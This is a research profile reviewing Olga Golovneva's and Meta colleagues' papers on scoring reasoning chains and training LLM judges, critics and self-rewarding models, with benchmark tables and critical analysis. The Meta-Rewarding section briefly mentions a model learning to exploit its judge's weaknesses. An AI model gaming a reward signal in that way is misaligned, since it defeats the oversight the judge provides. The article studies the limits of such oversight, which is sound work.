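# Olga Golovneva's research on AI evaluators and reasoning failures

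## Golovneva's career and her early work on scoring reasoning steps

Olga Golovneva is a machine-learning researcher who has published from Meta since 2022. Her papers are mostly about language models, the systems behind chatbots. The two recurring problems in them are how to judge the quality of text that a model writes, and why models that can do difficult tasks fail at some very simple ones.

dblp's *Olga Golovneva*, her entry in a bibliography of computer science, lists 21 distinct works from 2020 to the end of 2025. The earliest concern conversational agents: how to carry over what a model has learned in one language to another, and how to generate extra training data where little exists. A 2022 paper on understanding Arabic continues that line. By December 2022 she was at Meta and working on reasoning. She is first author on six of the 21, including two on reasoning steps and three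 on failures that come from training order and from the way models track position and context (reverse training, contextual position encoding and multi-token attention). On the papers about models that judge other models she stands further down the list. She is seventh of ten authors on Shepherd, which concerns written criticism of answers, and third on both Self-Taught Evaluators and Meta-Rewarding Language Models.

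In 2025 she also worked on choosing and writing training prompts, reusing discarded web text, and learning from conversations with users. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, August 2025) lists her affiliation as FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory. She is also the last of 14 authors on *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026), which the team revised on 11 November 2026. Two of her long-standing co-authors at FAIR, Jason Weston and Sainbayar Sukhbaatar, worked on it too, so she is probably still at Meta, though the firm evidence dates from August 2025.

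Golovneva's public record consists of papers and one talk. The programme of a workshop at the ICLR 2025 machine-learning conference lists her *Keynote #3* under Meta AI, without an abstract. All but a few of the papers have four or more authors. They report what a team built and measured, not her personal opinions about the risks of AI.

### Terms

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Attention determines how much each earlier token influences the current one. Many models now write a reasoning chain, a sequence of steps, before the final answer.

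Having people evaluate answers and reasoning chains is slow and expensive. An LLM judge is a language model that assesses another model's answer instead, usually writing out its reasons before giving a verdict (the papers call this "LLM-as-a-Judge"). Such judges have quirks, including position bias, a tendency to favour an option because of where it appears in the prompt. A critique model describes in words what is wrong with an answer and how to improve it.

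Developers can use an evaluator's verdicts as training data. A preference pair is two outputs for the same input, with one marked as better. A reward model scores outputs, and developers then train another model to get higher scores. In self-improvement, a model learns from data that it, or a similar model, has generated and labelled. Each round starts from an existing model, called the seed model.

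Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to keep supervision of AI reliable when people cannot easily check its work themselves, as with a long proof or a large program. If a machine does the checking, people need grounds for trusting that machine. The reversal curse is a failure in which a model that has learned "A is B" cannot answer questions that need "B is A".

### ROSCOE

By 2022 researchers had found that language models often answer better when the prompt tells them to set out their steps first. The steps had a second attraction, which was that a person could read them. But Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, pointed out that nobody knew how often the stated steps actually support the answer. They gave GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of the time, a note about a woman from Virginia who is visiting the city with the famous market where they throw the fish, and who goes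 home next Tuesday. Is she likely to be near the Pacific this weekend? GPT-3 answered no. One of its steps correctly placed Virginia on the East Coast. Another held that the market could be anywhere in the world. (It is in Seattle.)

The team read model-written explanations by hand and defined nine types of error. Four are bad grammar, wrong arithmetic, a step that repeats an earlier one, and steps that contradict each other. A factuality error misstates a detail of the question, for example by attributing Anakin's ten fish to Locsin. A hallucination adds information that is not in the question and is irrelevant or wrong, while a redundant step may be true but is not needed for the answer. The last two types are leaving out a step that the answer needs and lacking general knowledge, such as the number of inches in a foot.

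ROSCOE is a set of 18 scores in four families. Each score runs from 0 (failure) to 1 (perfect). The largest family, semantic alignment, has ten scores that compare a chain with the question piece by piece. Semantic similarity has three, which compare whole chains or whole steps. The two logical-inference scores use a separate model that estimates the probability that one sentence contradicts another. One score covers contradictions between any two steps, and the other covers contradictions between any step and the question. Each is 1 minus the highest probability found, so a single contradiction lowers the score for the whole chain. Language coherence has three scores, which cover grammar and how predictable the text is to an older model, GPT-2.

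The alignment score is the core of the suite. An embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get lists pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two lists is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. For step *i* of a chain, the score is

alignment of step *i* = [1 + highest cosine between step *i* and any sentence of the question] / 2

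The average over all steps is called Faithfulness-Step. Suppose a chain has three steps whose closest matches in the question have cosine similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. The steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, so the chain's faithfulness is 2.3 divided by 3, or about 0.77.

That number measures how closely a step resembles the question, not whether the step is correct. One of the team's examples of an arithmetic error gives 20 × 20 as 40 bags of fertiliser in a truck. The correct sentence differs by a single zero, so both will get nearly the same score. A correct step can also score poorly. The third step in the example above, which scored 0.6, might state that a foot has 12 inches, which is true and necessary but unlike anything in the question. A chain that only copied the question would score a perfect 1, while a step with a cosine of zero, which has nothing to do with the question, still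 gets 0.5.

The team tried to make the embeddings more sensitive to errors by fine-tuning the embedding model on correct solutions and corrupted versions of them, so that it would learn to separate the two. They also built scores that compare a chain with a reference solution. Seven of the 18 scores depend on someone having written a reference, including the dedicated scores for missing steps, missing common knowledge, redundancy and hallucination. This is a problem for scalable oversight, because the hard cases are the ones where no worked solution exists.

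For the first test, the team took six datasets with step-by-step solutions and used rules to add errors to half of the reasoning chains. They repeated a step, shuffled the numbers, changed an operation, or inserted a step from another problem. For the second test, five expert annotators marked errors in 965 reasoning chains that models, mostly GPT-3, had written for five other datasets.

The measure used in both was Somers' D, which shows how well one ordering predicts another. Across all possible pairs of one chain with an error and one without, D is the share that the metric orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. A D of 1 means perfect separation, and 0 means no better than chance. If there are no ties, a D of 0.5 means the metric orders three in four pairs correctly.

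On corrupted chains, the best ROSCOE family scored above 0.9 on four of the six datasets, and 0.88 and 0.79 on the other two. Older metrics, which compare two texts as wholes, never scored above 0.51. ROSCOE's correlations with human annotators' judgments were generally lower. The best ranged from 0.54 on SemEval, a set of questions about everyday situations, to 0.82 on DROP, which requires counting and comparison over a passage. The best on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 0.64. Golovneva and colleagues called most of these human correlations moderate.

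Even these figures somewhat overstate how well the metrics perform, because in both tests the team reported the highest correlation across all the error types in a dataset. The correlation of 1.0 on EQASC, a set of commonsense questions, comes from duplicated steps, which are among the easiest errors to detect. A user who does not know which type of error to expect cannot rely on getting correlations this high.

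The choice of embedding model also matters. On e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, an older metric called CTC-Consistency scored 0.65 and beat every version of ROSCOE except one, which scored 0.80 using an off-the-shelf embedding model instead of the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned embeddings gave the best result on only one of the five human-judged datasets. One plausible explanation is that the fine-tuned model, which was trained on rule-generated corruptions, learned to recognize that kind of corruption specifically.

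ROSCOE's scores separate sound chains from corrupted ones well within one dataset, but the threshold between them changes from one dataset to the next, which is another obstacle to using ROSCOE as an alarm. In the team's example, a threshold of about 0.95 on a score that detects repetition works on EntailmentBank, a set of science questions with proofs, but would flag almost every chain in EQASC, including the sound ones. The older metrics have the same weakness. A person could therefore use the scores to rank chains on a familiar kind of problem, but would need fresh labelled examples before using them to accept or reject chains on a new kind, where a supervisor most wants help.

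### PathFinder

*ROSCOE* left open whether such metrics could improve a model's answers. A year later, *PATHFINDER* (Golovneva, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) applied similar checks while the model was still generating its answer. Golovneva was first and corresponding author, and three of her six co-authors had also worked on *ROSCOE*.

PathFinder has a model build a tree of reasoning steps instead of the usual single chain, in which an early mistake can spoil the steps after it. Each node in the tree is a whole reasoning step. The model writes several alternative next steps for each partial chain the search has kept. The branching factor sets the number of alternatives, and the buffer size limits how many partial chains the search keeps at once.

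PathFinder prunes candidate reasoning steps when there are too many. It scores each new step by summing the log-probabilities the model assigned to its tokens and dividing by a length penalty. Steps the model was likely to generate score high, so the score measures fluency and confidence more than truth. The pruning is partly random at first so that unusual steps can survive, and the randomness halves at each further step.

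Two checks come directly from the problems ROSCOE addresses. The model must rewrite a new step if its cosine similarity with the question or an earlier step is above 0.9, or if a classifier finds that it contradicts the question or the earlier steps. After two failed attempts, the branch ends. A step that nearly copies the question is therefore rejected here, though it would get a top score for faithfulness in ROSCOE.

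The search ends with a pool of finished chains and must choose one. The simplest method counts trigrams, which are runs of three consecutive words or tokens. Each chain gets one point for every trigram it shares with each other chain in the pool, and the method chooses the chain with the most points. Like a vote, this assumes that an answer reached by many different chains is more likely to be right. If most of the chains share a mistake, the method will choose a chain that contains it. The alternative is an early, basic form of LLM judge called a verifier, a second language model that reads each chain and estimates the probability that it is correct.

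The team ran PathFinder on LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta, using three question sets: GSM8K, StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several facts) and CSQA (multiple-choice common sense). They also ran self-consistency, a simpler method that independently samples complete chains, here 16, and takes the most frequent final answer. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and the average gain over plain LLaMA-7B is in percentage points.

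| Method | GSM8K | StrategyQA | CSQA | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B alone | 11.0 | 61.1 | 43.3 | – |
| Self-consistency | 15.3 | 64.8 | 46.9 | 3.9 |
| PathFinder, trigram selection | 11.3 | 59.0 | 50.0 | 1.6 |
| PathFinder, FLAN-T5-XL as verifier | 11.7 | 60.8 | 55.1 | 4.1 |
| PathFinder, text-davinci-003 as verifier | 15.4 | 61.7 | 56.3 | 6.0 |

The paper's headline result is an average improvement of 6%. Only the method in the last row of the table achieves this, and it requires text-davinci-003, a model from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, to make the selection. Trigram selection, which needs no second model, improves accuracy by 1.6 points. All of that gain comes from CSQA; the change on GSM8K is negligible, and accuracy on StrategyQA falls by two points.

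Self-consistency is harder to beat. It uses no tree and doesn't check individual steps, but it outscores the trigram version of PathFinder on two of the three datasets and on average. Even with text-davinci-003, PathFinder only ties with self-consistency on GSM8K and loses by three points on StrategyQA, though it again wins by a large margin on CSQA.

Golovneva and colleagues caution that FLAN-T5-XL's training data had included CSQA and GSM8K. On its own, the model scores 85.4% on CSQA, far above the 55.1% that LLaMA-7B reaches with FLAN-T5-XL as its verifier, so the verifier may have already learned many of that dataset's answers. The arrangements that work best have a more capable model checking a less capable one, while scalable oversight has to deal with checkers that are less capable than the model they check.

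Better selection would improve accuracy considerably. The team calculated the accuracy of a perfect selector, one that picks a correct answer whenever the pool contains one, and stressed how far below it every real scorer and verifier they tried fell. All of these beat random choice, but they often failed to pick a correct chain that was in the pool. This is also why a larger tree is not always better. More branches make a correct chain more likely to appear, but they also add bad chains that an imperfect scorer can mistake for good ones. With trigram selection, accuracy rose with the branching factor up to a point and then fell.

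With trigram selection on CSQA, the tree outperformed a plain batch of complete chains only at a branching factor of eight or more. At that setting, generation for GSM8K took 5.3 GPU-hours on average, against 0.8 for the plain batch, and the ratio was a little worse on the other two datasets. The tree's compute grows with the branching factor times the number of chains in the buffer, while self-consistency's grows only with the number of chains and is easier to run in parallel. The team acknowledged the extra compute and hoped that better scorers would allow smaller trees.

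### Judging steps since 2025

Later scorers were better and no longer relied on resemblance. Xiong and colleagues, with Golovneva as fourth of seven authors, had a model finish each problem 16 times from successive points in a chain of reasoning, and labelled each step by how it changed the share of correct final answers. They then used reinforcement learning to train a judge that reasons in writing before giving its verdict. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first step that human annotators marked as wrong, their best 7-billion-parameter judge scored 61.9, against 39.7 for a conventional classifier trained on the same kind of labels. The judge can also check each chunk of reasoning as a model writes it, and the model rewrites rejected chunks up to five times. This raised a model of the same size from 73.3% to 79.0% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, using a judge built from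 that same model and no stronger verifier. The labels still require problems whose final answers a program can check. In 2026, Tan and colleagues applied judging much earlier, using a strong finished model to assess a new model's outputs during pretraining.

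## Training models to criticise and compare answers

Researchers can use ROSCOE scores to rank two reasoning chains, but a score doesn't include an explanation of what is wrong with the weaker one. In 2023 a Meta team that included Golovneva trained a model to write such explanations. A year later, a team that included her and four of the same colleagues trained a model to pick the better of two answers.

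### Shepherd

In *Shepherd*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B to critique answers in short written comments that include a verdict.

Most of the roughly 8,000 training examples came from Stack Exchange, a network of 173 question-and-answer sites, and from 16 Reddit forums such as AskHistorians and AskVet. The team treated each post as a question, the top-level comments as answers and the replies to those comments as critiques. Many replies are jokes or follow-up questions rather than critiques, so the team looked for phrases such as "disagree" or "you're right". They also collected replies that had prompted someone to edit the answer.

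The team then used votes as a proxy for accuracy. If a reply called the answer wrong, they kept it only when its score (upvotes minus downvotes) was above 2 and higher than the answer's. If the reply broadly agreed and suggested improvements, they wanted a popular answer, and dropped cases where the answer scored below 10 and the reply below 2. Votes reflect what a forum's readers believed, which is usually but not always true. The training data also kept the forums' tone, and one example begins "You are obviously wrong".

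The team also paid a specialist firm for more careful examples, at a quoted price of $8 each. Annotators saw a question and a candidate answer, mostly from reasoning datasets, along with a correct answer, which ROSCOE's reference-based scores also need. They described any errors and how to fix them, using error types close to ROSCOE's. After cleaning, 1,317 examples remained, about a third of them school mathematics problems. As the team added more of these examples to the forum data, GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, rated the resulting critiques more highly.

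The main test compared Shepherd's critiques with those of three other models on the same answers. Like Shepherd, Alpaca and SelFee started from LLaMA-7B, and their developers had fine-tuned them on text from ChatGPT (178,000 examples for SelFee). The third model was ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5. GPT-4 and human evaluators each picked the better of two critiques on 352 test cases. The figures are Shepherd's win rates in percent and appear to count a tie as half a win.

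| Shepherd against | GPT-4 judging | People judging |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 87.0 | 72.4 |
| SelFee | 53.0 | 59.7 |
| ChatGPT | 56.0 | 49.6 |

Human evaluators rated Shepherd about equal to ChatGPT, while GPT-4's ratings slightly favoured Shepherd. That was a good result for a 7-billion-parameter model in 2023, though GPT-4's ratings were not fully independent, because the team had also used GPT-4 to choose which version of Shepherd to test. Shepherd did best on a set of recent Reddit questions, where human evaluators gave it a win rate of 66.3% against ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that Shepherd generalises, since neither ChatGPT nor the LLaMA models had been trained on the questions. But Reddit was one of Shepherd's two sources of forum data, so it may have done well because the questions resembled its training data. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, its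 win rate against ChatGPT was only 38%.

The human evaluators also rated each critique from 1 to 7. A critique with the wrong verdict could get at most 3, and a 7 required a correct verdict with very useful advice. Shepherd earned more 7s than ChatGPT, but it also gave more wrong verdicts. That might be acceptable to someone who can check the answer, but the wrong verdicts matter more to someone who can't.

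GPT-4 was a poor judge when it rated critiques one at a time. Alpaca tended to praise whatever answer it received, and people gave its feedback an average of 2.91 out of 7. GPT-4 gave it 4.69, a score that would mean most of its verdicts were correct. GPT-4 also rated ChatGPT well above Shepherd (6.25 to 5.37), but preferred Shepherd when it saw the two side by side. (The human averages need some caution too, because ChatGPT's 4.59 is higher than its score on any of the seven datasets.) One question asked how many games a football team had won if it played 22 and won eight more than it lost. The correct answer was 15, but the answer under review was 22. A critique called 22 correct and then calculated 14. GPT-4 had the correct answer in its prompt but still gave the critique 5 out of 7, a score meant for feedback that clearly confirms an answer is wrong. The researchers recommended using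 GPT-4 only for side-by-side comparisons.

A model can judge an answer correctly but give bad reasons. Asked what frogs eat, one model answered that they eat insects and other small invertebrates, and that some species also eat fruit, vegetables and nectar. The dataset's own answer is insects. Alpaca, SelFee and ChatGPT all accepted the model's answer, and only Shepherd rejected it. The rejection is defensible, because plant-eating is very rare among adult frogs. But Shepherd's critique also included the claim that some species are herbivores that live mainly on plants, fruit and vegetables, which is a bigger mistake than the one in the answer. Its proposed correction repeated the claim. A grader who looked only at the verdict would give Shepherd credit for a critique that would misinform a reader who knew nothing about frogs.

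### Self-Taught Evaluators

A model's choice between two answers is much easier to grade than a paragraph of criticism, provided the better answer is already known. Normally, people have to label thousands of pairs of answers to show which is better. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to automatically produce pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The paper lists Golovneva as one of three equal contributors.

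The method is a loop. The train question below is invented to show how a single prompt passes through it.

1. **Choose prompts.** The team started from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, sorted the prompts by type, and the team kept 20,582 reasoning prompts. Suppose one of them is: "My train leaves at 9.40 and the trip takes 95 minutes. When do I arrive?"
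2. **Write a good answer.** Mixtral answers in the usual way: 11.15.
3. **Alter the question.** Mixtral writes a closely related question with a different meaning: "My train arrives at 9.40 and the trip takes 95 minutes. When did I leave?"
4. **Answer the altered question.** The answer is 8.05, which is right for the new question and wrong for the old one. The two answers now form a preference pair, with 11.15 as the better one.
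5. **Sample judgments.** A judge model sees the original question and both answers in random order. It writes 15 judgments, each with reasons and a verdict. If 11 of them favour 11.15, the program throws away the other four and keeps one of the 11 at random. If all 15 are wrong, it drops the pair.
6. **Retrain.** The team fine-tunes the seed model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, to write judgments like those it kept. The resulting judge supplies the 15 judgments for the next round, but the fine-tuning itself starts from the original seed model every time.

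The team tried replacing steps 3 and 4 with a direct request for a bad answer. After one round, the judge scored 80.7 on their main benchmark, compared with 83.8 using altered questions. This is probably because a deliberately bad answer is often obviously bad, while the answer to an altered question is fluent and competent, so the judge has to read the original question to see the problem.

The filter in step 5 removes only those pairs on which the judge is almost always wrong. Even a judge that chose between the two answers at random would reach the right verdict at least once in 15 tries on all but about one pair in 33,000. The filter also checks only the verdict, so a judgment that reaches a sound conclusion for bad reasons, like Shepherd's on frogs, would pass.

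The main benchmark was *RewardBench* (2024), a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, so guessing scores 50%. In the table, "labelled data" means HelpSteer2, a set of about 10,000 human annotations that the team used with the same training procedure.

| Judge | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
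| Self-taught, round 1 | 83.9 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 |
| Self-taught, round 5 | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
| Labelled data, round 1 | 85.6 | 96.9 | 70.0 | 88.8 | 86.7 |
| Labelled data, round 4 | 87.0 | 94.1 | 77.2 | 91.6 | 85.1 |
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | 84.3 | 95.3 | 74.3 | 87.2 | 86.9 |

The overall gain of 13 points put the judge ahead of GPT-4, and taking the most common of 32 verdicts added another 0.4 points. But nearly all of the improvement came from the Chat Hard and Safety categories. The Reasoning score rose by only 2.5 points and was lower after the fifth round than after the first, even though every training prompt was a reasoning prompt.

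Synthetic data and human labels performed more similarly than the headline result suggests. After one round of training, labelled data produced the better judge, and synthetic data overtook it only after further rounds. Mixing the two kinds of data gave at most 85.8 after one round, hardly more than labelled data alone. A conventional reward model that Nvidia trained on HelpSteer2 reached 88.8. The method therefore roughly matched the results of training on 10,000 human annotations, with a small fraction of the human effort.

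On MT-Bench, which measures agreement with people's preferences between chatbot answers, the judge improved only slightly, from 77.8% for the seed model to 78.9% in the fifth round, with a dip below the seed model in round four. The share of held-out HelpSteer2 pairs that the judge got right in both orders rose from 56.5% to 60.6%. The final judge still showed position bias, scoring 91.1 on RewardBench when the better answer always came second and 85.5 when it always came first.

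Wang and colleagues describe the method as using no human annotation, which is true only in the sense that no person labelled preference pairs for the training loop. People wrote the prompts, and the seed model had already learned from a great deal of human feedback about what a good answer looks like. The team acknowledge that the seed model must be "reasonably aligned" to human preferences, so the method extends the use of existing human feedback but cannot start without any. The judge also learned partly from another model, Mixtral, which supplied the answers and the first round of judgments. When Llama did both jobs in that round, the score was 81.4 instead of 83.9.

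### Subtle errors

The answer 8.05 is wrong because it belongs to a different question. A supervisor is usually more worried about an answer that addresses the right question but has one bad step in the middle. Practice at spotting the first kind of mistake may not help a model spot the second.

The makeup of RewardBench gives some reason for doubt. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), its sources include adversarial examples from the LLMBar dataset and pairs of correct and buggy programs. The LLMBar examples make up most of the Chat Hard category, and many of them pair a good answer with an answer to a slightly different instruction. Wang and colleagues made their training data the same way, and their judge improved most on Chat Hard, by 25 points. It improved least on Reasoning, the category that contains the buggy programs.

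An experiment in the same paper also suggests that judges learn mainly to spot the kind of error they are trained on. For one round, the team replaced the altered questions with right and wrong solutions to the same school mathematics problems. The Reasoning score rose to 83.0, slightly above the 81.6 from altered questions in that comparison. The Chat Hard score, which altered questions had raised to 70.6, stayed at the seed model's level.

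Some of the training pairs contained no error. In the paper's sample judgment, a user asks for the percentage difference between 16,200 and 12,000. Both answers calculate 35% in the same way, but one calls it a "difference" and the other an "increase". The judge chooses "difference" as the more specific term, though "increase" is arguably more precise. Training on judgments like this teaches a model to invent a reason for preferring one of two equally good answers.

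In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later ran outside tests of a 70-billion-parameter Self-Taught Evaluator on newer benchmarks. JudgeBench contains hard pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and RM-Bench tests sensitivity to small differences in content. The third column gives the share of JudgeBench pairs that a model judged correctly in both answer orders.

| Model | RewardBench | JudgeBench | JudgeBench, both orders | RM-Bench |
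|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, no judge training | 84.5 | 63.1 | 46.9 | 73.6 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator, 70B | 90.5 | 63.1 | 47.7 | 74.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B, no judge training | 89.9 | 67.1 | 53.0 | 85.2 |
| JudgePanel, 14B | 91.3 | 74.5 | 68.0 | 87.5 |

The Self-Taught Evaluator leads plain Llama-3.3 by six points on RewardBench, but by only one point on RM-Bench and not at all on JudgeBench. Llama-3.3 is newer than the seed model in the 2024 paper, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training, which may have helped an older model catch up. Still, a judge that had learned to find subtle errors in general should have kept more of its lead. A general reasoning model of the same size did better on both harder tests without any training as a judge.

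The table also shows that RewardBench now does little to separate judges. JudgePanel leads the Self-Taught Evaluator by less than a point on RewardBench but by 11 points on JudgeBench. Qian and colleagues first trained JudgePanel on written discussions in which several strong models debated which answer was better, then used reinforcement learning. They kept only the discussions whose verdict matched a human vote, so their method uses human labels again.

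### Trained judges since 2025

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shares five authors with *Self-Taught Evaluators*, though not Golovneva. It kept the earlier paper's altered questions but changed most of the rest of the method. It used 17,000 pairs made with altered questions and added 5,000 in which the worse answer was a wrong solution to the same mathematics problem. The model wrote its own judgments and received a reward whenever the verdict was correct, instead of imitating selected judgments. Training included every pair in both orders.

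This training raised Llama-3.3-70B's RewardBench score from 85.4 to 93.3, and its score in the Reasoning category from 89.6 to 94.9. On a subset of JudgeBench, the share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders rose from 48.6% to 60.0%. So training can make judges better at finding subtle errors. It is unclear how much the mathematics pairs contributed, because the main results do not separate their effect from that of reinforcement learning. EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained on the same data by a different method, reached 56.6% on the JudgeBench subset, which suggests that the data accounts for a good part of the improvement. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger general reasoning model, reached 68.9%.

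Two of the older weaknesses remained. J1's agreement with human preferences on a large set of chatbot comparisons rose only from 65.9% to 66.3%, a similarly small change to the one on MT-Bench the year before. The 70-billion-parameter judge still changed its verdict on about a fifth of JudgeBench pairs when the answers swapped places. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a version that scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers cannot affect its verdict. It gave both answers the same score in 17% of cases and reached the same 60.0%.

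By then RewardBench was too easy for the best models. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a successor, *RewardBench 2*, from 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. A judge usually has to find the one good answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. Models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

One of its six domains, Focus, uses LLMBar's altered-prompt method to make the bad answers. The leading model in 2025, a reward model called Skywork-Reward-V2, scored 98.4 on Focus but only 77.6 on mathematics and 66.3 on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as an LLM judge, did better on mathematics (89.8) than on Focus (80.5). Noticing that an answer misses the question is evidently a different skill from noticing that it contains a mistake.

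Some of the largest gains in 2026 came without training a judge. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a model write a page of guidance for each domain on how to compare answers, based on 100 labelled examples, and then put the guidance in the judge's prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 68.3 to 86.8 on five of the six domains of RewardBench 2, where Skywork's 2025 model averages 84.7. Its score for precise instructions rose from 45.0 to 76.1 and for mathematics from 70.7 to 84.7. Safety rose from 68.0 to 96.4, though the guidance may mostly have conveyed which refusals this benchmark counts as correct. The guidance also helped specialised judges such as Rubric-ARM, a trained 8-billion-parameter model, which went from 62.0 to 75.4.

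Having a model judge each case several times is another cheap alternative to training. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) reports that a small model with no extra training scored 79.2% on most of RewardBench 2 when it judged each case eight times. Adding explicit criteria raised its score to 81.5%, which matched the full-size model with eight judgments per case at about a quarter of the cost.

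A reward model that judges answers more accurately does not always train a better chatbot. By late 2024, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* had found that among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse chatbots when used for training. Malik and colleagues found that, across 113 reward models, scores on their new benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with results when the models were used to pick the best of 16 finished answers. For reinforcement learning, the benchmark was a rough guide at best. Reward models that scored from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good chatbots, and some high scorers did badly because they came from a different model family than the chatbot being trained.

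Part of the explanation is that training depends on differences between rewards. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) examines a common form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes eight answers to each prompt and learns from how their rewards compare. If the judge gives all eight the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt, however accurate the judge is on a benchmark that uses pairs of answers.

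## Training a model to judge its own judgments

Developers usually freeze a judge before they use its verdicts to train another model. As that model's answers improve, the judge may no longer be able to tell which are better, and training stalls. In 2024, two overlapping teams at Meta instead had one model both write answers and judge them, so that its judging could improve along with its writing. Golovneva worked on the second of their two papers.

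### Self-Rewarding Language Models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) began by fine-tuning Llama 2 70B on 3,200 good answers written by people and 1,630 judgments of answers, each with reasons and a score out of 5. A model had written the judgments, and the team kept only those whose scores matched the order in which people had ranked the answers.

Then, in each round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair. The team trained the model on these pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred output more likely relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. The resulting model wrote and judged the answers for the next round.

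Two rounds of training raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.9% to 20.4%. In this benchmark, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with answers from GPT-4 Turbo. The model's average answer also grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters, and LLM judges tend to prefer longer answers, so length may explain part of the gain. The model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning.

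The model also became a slightly better judge. It ordered pairs of answers the same way people did 78.7% of the time before the loop and 81.7% after it, although the loop included no training in judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that gets better at following instructions in general also gets better at following the instructions for judging. The human-ranked examples had raised this figure much more, from 65.1% to 78.7%.

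### How Meta-Rewarding works

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that training should improve a model's judging directly rather than as a side effect. If the judge does not keep up, training stalls or the model learns to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Golovneva is one of the paper's eight authors. It first appeared in 2024 and was published in November 2025.

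A single model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, plays three roles. The actor answers prompts, the judge scores those answers, and the meta-judge picks the more accurate of two judgments of the same answer. The team first fine-tuned the model on the human-ranked judging examples from the earlier paper, then trained it for four rounds with 5,000 machine-written prompts in each.

In every round the model writes 7 answers per prompt and judges each answer 11 times, which comes to about 385,000 judgments. An answer's reward is its average score. To stop answers from getting longer each round, the team did not simply pair the best-scoring answer with the worst. They treated answers with similar scores as equally good and let length decide between them. A setting called ρ (rho) determines how wide these tiers are:

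top tier = from (1 − ρ) × highest score + ρ × lowest score, up to the highest score

bottom tier = from the lowest score, up to (1 − ρ) × lowest score + ρ × highest score

Suppose the seven scores run from 3 to 5 and ρ is 0.4. The top tier starts at 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2, and the bottom tier ends at 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8. The preferred answer is the shortest one that scores between 4.2 and 5, and the rejected answer is the longest one between 3 and 3.8. A short answer that scores 4.3 can therefore be chosen over a long one that scores 5. In the first round, the team turned this rule off (ρ = 0) and only filtered out pairs with a very long preferred answer. They set ρ to 0.32 for the next two rounds and 0.4 for the last.

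The training data for the judge comes from the answer whose 11 scores vary the most, because the judge is least consistent there. The meta-judge compares all 55 pairs of the 11 judgments, in both orders. A win from the favoured position counts for less. For example, if the judgment shown first wins 60% of the time, a win in first position counts as 0.4 and a win in second position counts as 0.6.

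The program then converts these results into Elo scores, the kind of rating that chess players have. It finds the 11 numbers that best explain the wins and losses, assuming that

probability that judgment *m* beats judgment *n* = 1 / (1 + e^(Elo of *n* − Elo of *m*))

Two judgments with equal Elo scores each have a 50% chance of winning, while a judgment that leads by 1 point has a 73% chance. The highest- and lowest-scoring judgments form a preference pair, unless the winning judgment is too long. DPO then trains the model on both the answer pairs and the judgment pairs.

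### Results

The table shows the main results in percent. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult user questions. The last two columns show how often the model's judgments agreed with GPT-4's labels for 170 pairs of answers and with people's rankings of human-written answers.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Agreement with GPT-4 | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 22.9 | 20.6 | 56.0 | 62.8 |
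| After human-ranked examples | 25.5 | 24.2 | 51.5 | 63.2 |
| Self-Rewarding, round 4 | 35.5 | 27.3 | 53.0 | 61.5 |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 2 | 32.7 | 27.4 | 55.1 | 66.6 |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 4 | 39.4 | 29.1 | 57.4 | 63.0 |

The answers clearly improved. On AlpacaEval 2, with scores corrected for length, the 8-billion-parameter model overtook an early version of GPT-4, and its answers grew by only about 100 characters. It improved in 17 of 18 question categories, though only slightly in mathematics. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) later noted that self-rewarding methods did poorly in mathematics and proposed having the model judge individual steps instead.

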